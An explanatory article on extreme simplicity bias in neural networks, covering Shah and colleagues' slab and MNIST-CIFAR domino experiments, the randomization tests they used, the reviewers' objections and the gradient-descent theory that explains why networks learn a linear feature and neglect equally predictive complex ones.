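# Extreme simplicity bias: when neural networks ignore complex features that predict equally well

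## Predictive features and the idea of simplicity bias

A trained neural network shows extreme simplicity bias when it relies entirely on the simplest feature that suffices to predict the label. Changing other features has no effect on its output, even if they predict the label just as well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) reported the effect in networks trained on purpose-built data, including images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, where the networks used only the digit. Researchers already knew that trained networks tend to settle on simple functions when more complicated ones fit the data as well. Most who wrote about this milder simplicity bias considered it a strength, because it seemed to explain why networks succeed on data outside their training set.

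### Swans, bears and decision boundaries

Shah and colleagues introduce the subject with a program that sorts photographs of white swans from photographs of bears. This program is a classifier, a function that takes an input (here the colour values of all the pixels) and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A feature is any part or property of the input that can be used to predict the label. These photographs have at least two, colour and shape. Colour gives the right label for most of the photographs because most bears are brown or black, but it fails on polar bears. Shape gives the right label almost every time.

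A neural network computes its answer with many small units. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one layer of k such units computes

f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₖ·max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ),

where x is the list of pixel values and the v, w and b are adjustable numbers, the network's weights. The output is a score, which researchers call a logit. If swans carry the label +1 and bears the label −1, a positive logit means "swan", a negative one means "bear", and a logit far from zero means a confident answer. Networks with more than two classes produce one logit per class and choose the largest.

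Training starts from small random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the logits match the labels. A common loss for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)), where q is the label multiplied by the logit. For a swan, the loss is about 2.13 at a logit of −2, 0.69 at 0, and 0.13 at +2. The loss keeps falling as q grows but never reaches zero, so training can still lower it on a photograph that the network already classifies correctly. Gradient descent computes how the total loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation. SGD and its variants are the standard training methods.

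The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the logit is exactly zero, where the answer changes from one label to the other. If the classifier compares a single weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, the boundary is linear, which means a straight line for inputs with two coordinates and a flat surface for inputs with more. Average brightness is a weighted sum of pixel values, so a rule based on colour is close to linear. A rule based on shape needs a nonlinear boundary, because a pixel that shows a swan's neck in one photograph may show water in another, and so no fixed weighting of pixels can identify the neck. A ReLU network can build a nonlinear boundary out of flat pieces that meet at folds. When two features predict the label, the simple feature is the one that needs the less complicated boundary, here colour, and the other, here shape, is the complex feature.

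The margin of a data point is its distance to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change to the input that flips the prediction. The margin of a classifier is the smallest such distance over its training examples. Suppose two numbers represent each photograph, one for colour and one for shape, and every swan scores +1 on both and every bear −1 on both. A classifier that uses colour alone has its boundary at colour = 0, and every example lies at distance 1 from it. A classifier that adds the two numbers has a diagonal boundary, and every example lies at distance √2, about 1.41. With d equally predictive numbers, the distance grows to √d. Using more of the predictive features gives a larger margin because the smallest change that flips the prediction then has to shift several of them at once.

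A feature that predicts the label in training but not under the test conditions is a spurious feature, and one that predicts it in both is a core feature. Suppose the training photographs happen to contain no polar bears. Colour then predicts the label perfectly during training but misleads the classifier when it is tested on polar bears. A simple feature need not be spurious, since colour would still predict the label in a zoo without polar bears. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that the spurious features in real datasets tend to be simple ones, and much of the practical importance of their result depends on that hypothesis.

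### Simplicity bias as good news

Early interest in simplicity bias came from a different problem, generalization, meaning good performance on new examples as well as on the training set. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, so that there was no relation between image and label to learn. An image-recognition network with 1,649,402 weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same settings, the network again reached 100% in training, but it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. Randomly cropping the images and penalizing large weights, standard measures against overfitting that textbooks had treated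 as essential, raised that figure only to 89.05%.

Existing theory could not easily explain these numbers. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) write in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, classical learning theory guarantees that training accuracy is a fair guide to test accuracy if training selects from a set of functions with low capacity, meaning limited power to fit arbitrary labels. A network that can memorize random labels for a whole training set does not meet this condition. It can express many functions that fit the true labels perfectly but fail on new photographs. Yet training reliably arrives at one that succeeds, so something other than training accuracy must determine which function it selects.

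Between 2017 and 2019, several groups proposed that when many functions fit the training data equally well, neural networks tend to learn simple ones. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared networks trained on real images with networks trained on noise, and concluded that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, found that a linear classifier accounts for almost all of a network's early progress, and that the network retains this early learning as it moves on to more complex functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that the preference comes from the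 network itself, because randomly drawn weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones.

These proposals use similar terms but don't fully agree. Arpit and Nakkiran describe an order of events during training, and Nakkiran and colleagues caution that a network whose answers agree with a linear classifier may still have a very complicated decision boundary. Valle Pérez and colleagues doubt that SGD is the fundamental source of generalization, because networks also generalize when trained with other optimization methods. The disagreement matters in practice because a different optimizer might remove a bias that the optimizer produces, but a bias built into the architecture would probably survive the change.

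All of this made simplicity bias look benign, and Sterkenburg and colleagues name Wilson (2025) and Mingard and colleagues (2025) among those who still defend that view. Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical. The classical theorems concern sets of functions, and they hold equally well for a small set of only complicated functions. For individual functions, Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that ties simplicity to accuracy on new data, and they point out that how simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it. A preference for simple functions therefore helps when the true rule is simple in the relevant sense, which is an assumption about the world. Valle Pérez and colleagues make this assumption openly, since they expect real-world functions to have a good deal of structure, and they report that their own network generalized badly when the target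 function was complex.

In this literature, "generalization" also has a narrow meaning, which is performing well on new examples from the same source as the training examples. A classifier that tells swans from bears by colour generalizes very well in this sense if neither the training examples nor the new ones include a polar bear. The evidence from 2016 to 2019 does not address how networks perform when the new examples include kinds that were missing from training, such as polar bears.

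In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues claimed that earlier work had looked only at the positive side of simplicity bias. A NeurIPS reviewer objected, pointing to a paper on "shortcut learning", the reliance on cues that work in training and fail elsewhere, which had also discussed the harms of simplicity bias. The reviewer agreed, however, that the positive view was more common.

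### Large margins and brittle networks

Shah and colleagues took up the subject because an observation conflicted with a theorem from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). The theorem applies to linear classifiers trained on linearly separable data, meaning data whose classes at least one linear boundary separates without error. Usually infinitely many boundaries do so, and the logistic loss does not specify which to choose. Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent nonetheless converges to the boundary with the largest margin.

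This happens because, once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, the loss can keep falling only if the weights keep growing. As they grow, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score, so the examples closest to the boundary soon outweigh the rest, and the boundary slowly turns until it lies as far from them as possible. After t steps, the remaining error in direction is of order 1/log t for almost all datasets, while the loss falls like 1/t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss shrinks about a thousandfold, but the error in direction only halves. By the time of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep learning theory, the theorem had become a standard example of how an optimizer can select one solution among many that fit equally well.

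A large margin was an attractive explanation for why networks generalize well, but it also implies a robustness that real networks lack. A classifier with the largest possible margin is by construction hard to fool, and in the two-number version of the swan example it would weigh colour and shape equally. But Szegedy and colleagues had shown in 2013 that very small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can flip a trained network's prediction, and other researchers had found that networks often do badly when the test data differ somewhat from the training data.

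Shah and colleagues thought that earlier accounts fell short because of the data they considered. The linear theory left out nonlinear features, and the work on simplicity bias had neither a precise definition of "simple" nor a setting that reproduced the brittleness of trained networks. They therefore built datasets in which a simple feature and a complex feature each predict the label. A large network can learn a bent boundary that uses both features and stays far from every example. The trained networks instead learned a straight boundary that used only the simple feature, which left a smaller margin between the boundary and the nearest examples.

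Later theory suggests that the conflict arose partly because "margin" has two meanings. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) credits Lyu and Li (2019) with extending the theorem to a broad family of nonlinear networks. In these networks, gradient descent favours a large margin in the space of weights, which means that it tends towards weights that are small relative to the scores they produce. For a linear classifier, this amounts to a large distance between the examples and the boundary. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a large margin in the space of weights does not guarantee a large distance from the boundary. They considered about d examples, each with d coordinates and nearly at right angles to the others. Some network classifies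 all of these examples correctly, and flipping its prediction on any of them takes a change of size around √d. But gradient descent with very small steps, once it fits the data, tends towards networks in which a change of roughly constant size, however large d is, is enough to flip the prediction on any of the examples.

Their proof covers only datasets that are small relative to the number of coordinates, or in which few examples sit exactly at the margin, although in their experiments the same perturbation also worked on much larger datasets. The result bears on the argument of Shah and colleagues in two ways. First, it resolves the apparent paradox that a network can maximize the margin and still be brittle, because margin maximization implies robustness in linear models but not in nonlinear networks. Second, the networks were brittle even though nobody had planted a simple feature beside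 a complex one in the data, so the neglect of complex features can be at most one of several sources of brittleness.

A network that neglects shape might not detect it at all, or it might detect shape somewhere in its layers without using it in the output. The cause of the bias is also disputed. Shah and colleagues attribute it to standard training procedures such as SGD, while one of the NeurIPS referees suspected the loss function. Another referee asked whether handwritten digits really are simpler than photographs. That they are is intuitive but hard to justify without defining "simple", and researchers have since offered several incompatible definitions. For anyone building a classifier that will have to recognize polar bears, the most important question is whether a change in training can make the network use the complex feature.

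## The slab and domino experiments and what they found

Colour and shape are hard to experiment on. Changing the shape of a swan in a photograph also changes the colour of some pixels, and nobody knows how many flat pieces a decision boundary needs to separate images with a swan's neck from those without. Shah and colleagues therefore built datasets from features whose complexity they could set in advance and which they could change one at a time. Most of their datasets consist of lists of fifty numbers, and one consists of images.

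### Blocks and slabs

Each of the fifty numbers, or coordinates, follows one of three rules, which Shah and colleagues call blocks. In the linear block, positive examples get a random number between 0.1 and 1, and negative examples get one between −1 and −0.1. A single threshold at zero separates the classes, with a gap of 0.2 between them.

The noisy linear block fills that gap by giving a fraction p of the examples a random number between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of label. The rest are generated as in the linear block. No rule based on this coordinate alone can beat 50% accuracy on the randomized examples, so the best possible accuracy from this coordinate is 1 − p/2, or 95% when p = 0.1.

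In a k-slab block, the two classes alternate over k separate intervals. The 3-slab block has the negative examples in the middle, between about −0.27 and 0.27, and the positive examples on both sides, from about 0.47 to 1 and from −1 to −0.47. One threshold cannot separate them. For example, a threshold at 0.37 separates the positive examples on the right but leaves those on the left with the negatives, so it classifies only 75% of the examples correctly. Two thresholds classify all of them correctly. A 5-slab block has five intervals, each 0.24 wide. One class occupies the middle interval and the two end intervals, and the other class occupies the remaining two, so separating them takes four thresholds. A 7-slab block needs six. In every block the values stay between −1 and 1 and the gap between neighbouring intervals is 0.2, so a slab coordinate offers the same margin as the linear one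 and differs only in the number of thresholds it needs.

Shah and colleagues base their definition of simplicity on that number. A feature's complexity is the minimum number of pieces that a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The linear and noisy linear blocks need one piece, and a k-slab block needs k − 1. Shah and colleagues later told the conference reviewers that this definition is equivalent to counting the units that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs to fit the data perfectly.

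They combined the blocks into several datasets, four of which matter here.

| Dataset | Simplest coordinate | The other 49 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | linear, 1 piece | 5-slabs, 4 pieces each |
| LMS-7 | linear, 1 piece | 7-slabs, 6 pieces each |
| MS-(5,7) | 5-slab, 4 pieces | 7-slabs, 6 pieces each |
| Noisy LMS-7 | noisy linear, 1 piece, at most 95% accurate | 7-slabs, 6 pieces each |

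LMS stands for "linear and multiple slabs". MS-(5,7) has no linear coordinate, so it can be used to test whether networks prefer linear features in particular or whichever feature is simplest. Except for the noisy linear coordinate, every coordinate in these datasets predicts the label perfectly on its own. The slab coordinates are independent of one another apart from their shared link to the label, so a network that used all fifty coordinates would have fifty separate pieces of evidence for each answer.

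Shah and colleagues apply a random rotation to the whole fifty-dimensional dataset before training. The rotation preserves all distances, and therefore all margins, but makes each network input a mix of all fifty features. Without this step, a network might rely on the simple feature just because that feature has its own input. After the rotation, the network has to find a feature's direction, whether the feature is linear or a slab.

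### Dominoes

The image dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, has the same structure as the LMS datasets with one simple and one complex feature. The simple feature is a handwritten digit from MNIST, and the complex one is a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in the first class has a 0 above an automobile, and every image in the second class has a 1 above a truck. Shah and colleagues padded the digits with blank pixels and copied them into all three colour channels to match the format of the photographs, so the joined image is 64 pixels high and 32 wide. They made 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Because two joined squares look like a domino, later papers, including *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), call data of this kind Dominoes.

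A network can tell the two classes apart using the digit, the vehicle or both. Its accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't reveal which it uses, because in those images the digit and the vehicle always indicate the same class.

### Redrawing one feature at random

To find out which feature a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues break the link between one feature and the label. They replace the feature's value in each test example with one picked at random from the whole dataset, regardless of label, and leave the rest of the example and its label unchanged. The network's accuracy on the altered examples is called its randomized accuracy for that feature.

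The table illustrates the test with eight invented dominoes, the first four from the automobile class and the last four from the truck class. The two columns on the right each show one possible result, the first of redrawing the digits and the second of redrawing the photographs in a separate test.

| Image | Label | Original image | Digit after redrawing digits | Photograph after redrawing photographs |
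|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0, automobile | 0 | truck |
| 2 | −1 | 0, automobile | 1 | automobile |
| 3 | −1 | 0, automobile | 0 | automobile |
| 4 | −1 | 0, automobile | 1 | truck |
| 5 | +1 | 1, truck | 0 | automobile |
| 6 | +1 | 1, truck | 1 | truck |
| 7 | +1 | 1, truck | 1 | automobile |
| 8 | +1 | 1, truck | 0 | truck |

A classifier that looks only at the digit, answering −1 for a 0 and +1 for a 1, gets all eight original images right. After the digits change, it is right on images 1, 3, 6 and 7 and wrong on the rest, a score of 0.5. The photographs still show the correct vehicle in all eight images, but this classifier ignores them. In the other test, where the photographs change and the digits stay the same, it gets all eight right again. A classifier that looks only at the photograph would produce the opposite pattern.

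If the two classes are equally common, a score of 0.5 after redrawing a feature means that the classifier's correct answers had depended entirely on that feature, because nothing else in the image helped it. An unchanged score means that its correct answers did not depend on the feature at all. With only eight images, a lucky redraw could easily leave five or six correct answers, but with 10,000 test images, chance moves the score by only about half a percentage point.

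Accuracy alone can still miss a weak influence. Suppose a third classifier uses both halves but gives the digit three times the weight, so that the digit changes the logit by +3 or −3 and the vehicle changes it by +1 or −1. The digit then always determines the sign of the logit. Accuracy stays perfect when the photographs change and falls to 0.5 when the digits change, just as it would for a classifier that ignores photographs.

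Shah and colleagues therefore also compute the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which depends on how the network ranks the examples. The examples are sorted from highest logit to lowest, and a cutoff moves down the list. At each position, precision is the share of examples above the cutoff that are positive, and recall is the share of all positive examples that lie above it. The AUC equals 1 if every positive example ranks above every negative one, and about 0.5 if the ranking is unrelated to the label and the classes are equally common. For the invented classifier that gives the photograph a small weight, the logits after redrawing the digits are 4 for images 6 and 7, 2 for images 2 and 4, −2 for images 5 and 8, and −4 for images 1 and 3. The photograph's small influence puts two trucks at the top of the list and two automobiles at the bottom, so the AUC is about 0.8, although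 the accuracy is only 0.5.

A third check compares the logits themselves before and after the change. In the example, redrawing the photographs turns some logits of 4 into 2 and some of −4 into −2, which neither accuracy nor AUC would register. To conclude that a network relies on one feature and ignores the rest, Shah and colleagues require all three signs. After the relied-on feature changes at random, accuracy and AUC must fall to 0.5 and the logits must look like a random reshuffling of the original ones across both classes. After all the other features change, accuracy, AUC and logits must stay as they were. (A reader who consults the original should know that the caption beneath its plot of logits exchanges the two cases. The definitions and the main text agree on the version given here.)

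### What the networks used

Shah and colleagues trained three kinds of network on the slab datasets, each with one layer and with two. In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives the output of every unit in the layer before. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at each position of the input, and a recurrent network reads the input one number at a time while maintaining an internal state. On LMS-5, the AUC after redrawing the linear coordinate was between 0.49 and 0.51 for all six networks, and after redrawing all 49 slab coordinates together it was 1.00. On MS-(5,7), the AUC was 0.50 after redrawing the single 5-slab and 1.00 after redrawing the 7-slabs. The 5-slab itself needs four thresholds, so these networks cannot have been using only linear features. They learned a fairly complicated boundary on one coordinate and ignored 49 coordinates that needed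 a somewhat more complicated one.

In fully connected networks with 100 hidden units, scrambling 49 predictive features also left the distribution of the positive examples' logits essentially unchanged. If scrambling had made the networks less confident, the logits of positive and negative examples would have moved closer together.

The networks ignored the slabs even though they could learn them from the data they had. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. Adding more complex features didn't make networks rely on them either. Shah and colleagues raised their number from 49 to 249, still with one simple feature, and trained a network with 2,000 hidden units. The AUC was again 0.50 after redrawing the simple feature and 1.00 after redrawing the 249 others. If reliance on a group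 of features grew with the total evidence it offers, redrawing 249 perfect predictors should have lowered the AUC at least slightly.

On the dominoes, they trained MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, four convolutional networks then widely used for image recognition. To check that the result did not depend on one choice of digits or vehicles, they repeated the experiment with two other pairings. One used the digits 1 and 4 instead of 0 and 1, and the other used photographs of airplanes and ships instead of automobiles and trucks. The table gives the AUC after redrawing the digit.

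| Network | Digits 0 and 1, automobile and truck | Digits 1 and 4, automobile and truck | Digits 0 and 1, airplane and ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

When the photograph was replaced with one drawn at random, the AUC was 1.00 in all twelve cases. A network shown a handwritten 1 above an automobile answered "truck class" as readily as if the photograph had shown a truck. Several scores in the table are slightly above 0.50, by more than chance would usually produce with 10,000 test images, so a trace of the photograph may have reached the output in some networks, but it made almost no difference to their answers.

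GoogLeNet, trained on the photographs alone, distinguished automobiles from trucks with 95.4% accuracy, so the architecture can learn the complex feature when the digit is absent. The two features in the dominoes are not quite equally predictive, because the digit allowed 100% accuracy and the photograph, for this network, slightly less. In the slab datasets, the simple and complex features are exactly equally predictive, and the outcome was the same.

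Other groups have since built their own versions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used collages of MNIST and CIFAR-10 tiles with ten classes instead of two. A standard ReLU network relied exclusively on the digits, and its accuracy on the photographs was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Changing the activation function, the rule by which each unit turns its input into an output, shifted this preference. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) treats the domino dataset as an established benchmark and randomly replaces halves in the same way to test whether a new training method learns to use the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also starts from the original result and reports a procedure that produces networks that do use the photographs.

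Some later versions change the task in a way that matters for comparing results. In *The Rich and the Simple*, the digit agrees with the label in only 95% of the images, while the photograph always does. A network that relies on the digit gets the remaining 5% wrong, so learning to recognize the vehicles would directly reduce its training error. This is not true of the original dominoes, because the digit alone already classifies every image correctly. A method that makes networks use the photograph in the 95% version may therefore fail on the original, and the two kinds of result should not be pooled.

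### A simple feature that is less reliable

When two features predict the label equally well, a network can use only the simpler one without losing accuracy, as long as new examples resemble the old ones. This defence of simplicity bias doesn't apply to Noisy LMS-7, where the linear coordinate allows at most 95% accuracy and each of the 49 slab coordinates allows 100%.

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units on 40,000 examples. For each of the six sizes, they tried 180 combinations of training settings, ran each for up to ten million updates, and kept the combination that did best on separate validation data. The selected networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training examples but only 94.0% to 94.9% on the test examples. Redrawing all 49 slab coordinates in the test data left accuracy at 94.1% to 94.6%, while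 redrawing the noisy linear coordinate lowered it to just under 50%. Networks trained on the slabs alone reached about 100% test accuracy, so including the linear coordinate had lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

The networks' training accuracy exceeded their test accuracy because they memorized training examples that the linear rule gets wrong. About 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples lie in the uninformative band, and a threshold at zero on the linear coordinate misclassifies about 2,000 of them, which limits its training accuracy to about 95%. A network with 98.4% training accuracy makes only 640 errors, and one with 99.9% makes 40, so the networks had found some way to classify most of those 2,000 examples correctly. If they had learned even one slab, they could also have classified the test examples in the band, and test accuracy would have risen towards 100%. It stayed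 at the level of the linear rule, so the networks had instead bent the boundary around individual training examples in ways that did not help with new ones.

The networks can hardly have memorized these examples using the linear coordinate alone. Along a single coordinate, each unit of a one-layer ReLU network can bend the output only once, so a network with 100 to 300 units can change its answer at most a few hundred times, far too few to sort 4,000 intermingled examples. The networks must have used the particular values that those examples happened to have on other coordinates. In that limited sense, they did respond to the slab coordinates. The randomization test does not detect this because it measures accuracy on new examples. For new examples in the band, the memorized exceptions amount to guesses whether or not the slabs are scrambled.

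This result fits better with the order of learning that Arpit and Nakkiran and their colleagues had described than with the idea that training selects the simplest function that fits the data. In their account, a network first learns the simplest useful pattern and deals with the remaining examples afterwards, which in noisy LMS-7 it did by memorizing them. Training that selected the simplest function should have found a slab, because six thresholds on one coordinate classify all 40,000 training examples correctly. A linear rule with well over a thousand memorized exceptions is much more complicated by any plausible count of pieces. When Shah and colleagues penalized large weights more heavily, the networks stopped fitting the exceptions, but accuracy stayed at 95% on both training and test data, even after ten million updates.

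The finding does not depend on the exact amount of noise. In the first version of the paper, Shah and colleagues used a linear coordinate that was only 90% predictive. Test accuracy was about 89%, and training accuracy was between 96.9% and 100%. The bias therefore persisted despite a ten-point difference in predictive power. These two settings do not show how large the difference must be before a network switches to the slabs.

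### What the reviewers objected to

The four NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about how much the experiments prove. One considered their breadth strong evidence that the effect comes from current training methods, and another was surprised more by the strength of such pitfalls than by their existence. The most critical reviewer cited the no-free-lunch theorems, which establish that no learning algorithm does better than another on average over all possible tasks. The reviewer argued that someone can construct data on which any given algorithm fails, so failures on constructed data are unsurprising. They thought the dominoes were possibly more realistic than the other datasets, but not enough to support the general claims. The area chair, who handled the submission, required Shah and colleagues to acknowledge the no-free-lunch point and added that they had no evidence that the bias hurts networks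 trained on natural images.

Shah and colleagues replied that their data were unlike the worst cases used to prove no-free-lunch theorems. They had designed the datasets to condense patterns that other researchers had found in real data, such as language models relying on a sentence's syntax and neglecting its meaning. This is a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, and the critical reviewer raised the score by a point in response. The theorems guarantee only that some bad dataset exists for every algorithm. They give no reason to expect that networks with ample capacity would ignore 249 perfect predictors in favour of one. But the reply doesn't show how often real data contain a simple and a complex feature that are both highly predictive, and experiments on slabs and dominoes cannot show this either.

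The area chair also asked what "feature" means in a natural image, where it could be a pixel, a patch or the output of a filter. The features in a domino are easy to identify because a horizontal line separates them. In a photograph of a swan, colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so an experimenter cannot randomize one and leave the other intact. The randomization test, as Shah and colleagues designed it, works only on data whose features can be randomized separately.

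The critical reviewer questioned whether digits are simpler than photographs, noting that Shah and colleagues offered no way to measure simplicity except in datasets where they had built it in. In response, they trained a linear classifier on each half of the dominoes separately. The classifier for digits reached 99.9% accuracy and the one for photographs 68.9%, although a deep network can reach 95.4% on the photographs. Under their own definition, this is good evidence that the digits are simpler, since one linear piece is almost enough for the digits and falls far short for the photographs. The test does not show how many pieces the photographs would need.

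The two halves also differ in ways other than the complexity of the boundary. The digits are bright strokes on a uniform dark background, while the photographs are cluttered and vary in colour and lighting. A network might, for instance, rely on the digits because of their strong contrast. The slab data isolate complexity better because every coordinate has the same range and the same gap between classes, so the main thing that varies is the number of thresholds. But the slabs don't resemble natural data, and the dominoes look more like real images, so it helps that both experiments gave the same result. There was still no general measure of simplicity after the dispute, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, still describe a broadly applicable one as elusive before they propose their own.

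The area chair asked whether networks ignored complex features only when there were many of them, since nearly all the experiments used fifty coordinates. The published paper's appendix shows that networks also ignored a single complex feature. In a test with just two coordinates, one linear and one 7-slab, the AUC was 0.51 after redrawing the linear coordinate and 1.00 after redrawing the slab. Tests with five and ten coordinates gave the same pattern.

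The most common complaint was overstatement. According to the first version of the abstract, the extreme nature of simplicity bias "explains" why small perturbations and shifts in the data degrade a network's performance. One reviewer objected that experiments on toy data can help us begin to understand such failures but cannot explain them, and lowered the score by a point after the rebuttal because its response to this objection seemed inadequate. The area chair wanted the speculation about robustness clearly marked as speculation, and preferably moved to a discussion section.

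Shah and colleagues agreed to state that their results apply to the datasets they had constructed and not necessarily in general. They also told the reviewers that they regarded simplicity bias as one important contributor to brittleness among others. They narrowed their claims in several places in the published text. For example, they had first written that neural networks rely exclusively on the simplest feature if all features have full predictive power, and they later added that this holds "for the datasets considered". But they kept the argument about robustness among the main results, and they still wrote in its heading that extreme simplicity bias leads to non-robustness.

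## Why gradient descent learns the linear feature and then stops

The networks in the slab experiments ignored coordinates that they learned easily once the simplest one was removed. An explanation has to show why training learns the linear coordinate before the slabs, and why it then fails to use the slabs even though they would increase the margin. A short calculation explains the first step for a network with one hidden layer. The second is harder to explain, and existing theories differ in how they explain it and in which kinds of network they cover.

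### The first gradient

Shah and colleagues did the calculation on a simplified dataset called LSN, for "linear, slab and noise". The labels +1 and −1 are equally common. The first coordinate equals the label. The second is a 3-slab shrunk to three points. It is 0 for every negative example, and +1 or −1 with equal probability for a positive one. Either of these coordinates alone determines the label. The other d − 2 coordinates are drawn from a standard normal distribution, independently of the label.

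A single ReLU unit with output v·max(0, w·x) is trained on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − q), where q is again the label y multiplied by the logit. While q is below 1, the loss falls by as much as q rises, so gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that raises q on average. When w·x is positive, the unit is on, and a small increase in the weight wᵢ changes q in proportion to v·y·xᵢ. When the unit is off, the same increase doesn't change q. The update to wᵢ is therefore proportional to v times the average of y·xᵢ over all examples, with examples where the unit is off counted as zero.

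For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ equals 1 in every example. All the examples pull in the same direction, and the total pull is v times the share of examples for which the unit is on. For the slab coordinate, y·x₂ is 0 in the negative examples and is +1 or −1 equally often in the positive ones. If the unit were on for all of them, the pulls would cancel exactly. In other words, the slab has zero correlation with the label, and a purely linear classifier would get no signal from it. A ReLU unit gets a signal only if it is on more often at one end of the slab than at the other:

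pull on w₂ = (v/4)·[P(on when x₂ = +1) − P(on when x₂ = −1)].

The factor 1/4 is there because each end of the slab holds a quarter of the data.

The noise coordinates make these probabilities easy to compute. Together they add a normally distributed amount to w·x, with a standard deviation r equal to the square root of the sum of the squared noise weights. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, then

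pull on w₁ = (v/4)·[Φ((w₁ + w₂)/r) + Φ((w₁ − w₂)/r) + 2Φ(−w₁/r)],

pull on w₂ = (v/4)·[Φ((w₁ + w₂)/r) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/r)].

Suppose there are 100 noise coordinates and all 102 weights have the same small positive value a, so that r = 10a. The unit is then on for 57.9% of the positive examples with slab value +1, 50% of those with slab value −1, and 46.0% of the negative examples. The pull on the linear weight is 0.500v and the pull on the slab weight is 0.020v, so the linear weight grows about 25 times as fast. The gap widens with more noise coordinates. With 10,000 of them, the pull on the slab weight falls to 0.002v, while the pull on the linear weight stays at 0.5v.

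The difference also grows during training. Suppose the linear weight has grown to 30a and the other weights have not changed. The unit is now on for 99.90% of the positive examples at one end of the slab and 99.81% at the other. The pull on the slab weight has dropped to about 0.0002v, a hundredth of its starting value, while the pull on the linear weight is still 0.500v. Once the linear coordinate determines whether a unit is on, the slab coordinate has almost no influence on it, so the cancellation is nearly perfect. Every example still contributes fully to the gradient at this point, so the effect doesn't depend on a small loss.

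### What Shah and colleagues proved

Theorem 1 of Shah and colleagues extends this calculation to a whole network over many steps. The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units and no bias terms. Each output weight v is +1/√k or −1/√k at random and stays fixed while the first layer is trained. The first-layer weights start as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and very small variance, 1/(d·k·log⁴ d). (The appendix proof uses log² d, which changes only logarithmic factors.) The number of training examples is at least of order d², each batch contains a fixed fraction of them, and d must be large compared with √k·log k. The step size η may shrink as d grows, but no faster than 1/√(log d).

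Under these conditions, with high probability, a constant number of steps produces a network whose error on new examples is at most one divided by a power of d. In every hidden unit j, the weights satisfy

- linear coordinate: |w₁ⱼ| = (2/√k)·(1 − c/√(log d)), up to an error of order 1/(√(dk)·log d)
- slab coordinate: |w₂ⱼ| is at most of order 1/(√(dk)·log d)
- all noise coordinates together: length at most of order 1/(√k·log d)

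where c is a constant. The linear weight is larger than the slab weight by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms. If the noise length is spread evenly over its d − 2 coordinates, each one has a weight of the same order as the bound for the slab. The network thus gives a perfect predictor no more weight than it might give a coordinate of pure noise. According to Shah and colleagues, this holds even if the gap between the classes is much narrower along the linear coordinate than along the slab.

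The proof works by induction over the steps. Each step adds about ηv/2 to the linear weight, which is the step size times the pull of one half computed above. The proof's upper limit on the slab weight grows by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, over the whole period. After t steps, q is close to tη/4 for every training example, so it approaches 1 after about 4/η steps, when the hinge loss and its gradient become zero. The theorem covers training only until just before that point, because the proof needs every example to have a positive loss.

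The theorem describes the weights exactly, but its scope is narrow. One condition in the proof requires the number of coordinates, d, to be at least exp((8c′/η)²), where c′ is always above 14. With a step size η of 1 or less, d would have to exceed e^12,800, whereas the experiments used fifty coordinates. The theorem therefore describes a limit, and its agreement with the experiments suggests, but doesn't prove, that the same mechanism operates at ordinary sizes. The theorem's network also has no adjustable constants, which puts the slab at a disadvantage, because without them a network of this form that used only the slab coordinate would give every negative example a logit of exactly 0.

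LMS-5 and LMS-7 have no noise, but the cancellation still applies because every slab coordinate is symmetric about zero within each class. The calculation doesn't explain why the networks preferred the 5-slab in MS-(5,7), since both the 5-slab and the 7-slabs are uncorrelated with the label.

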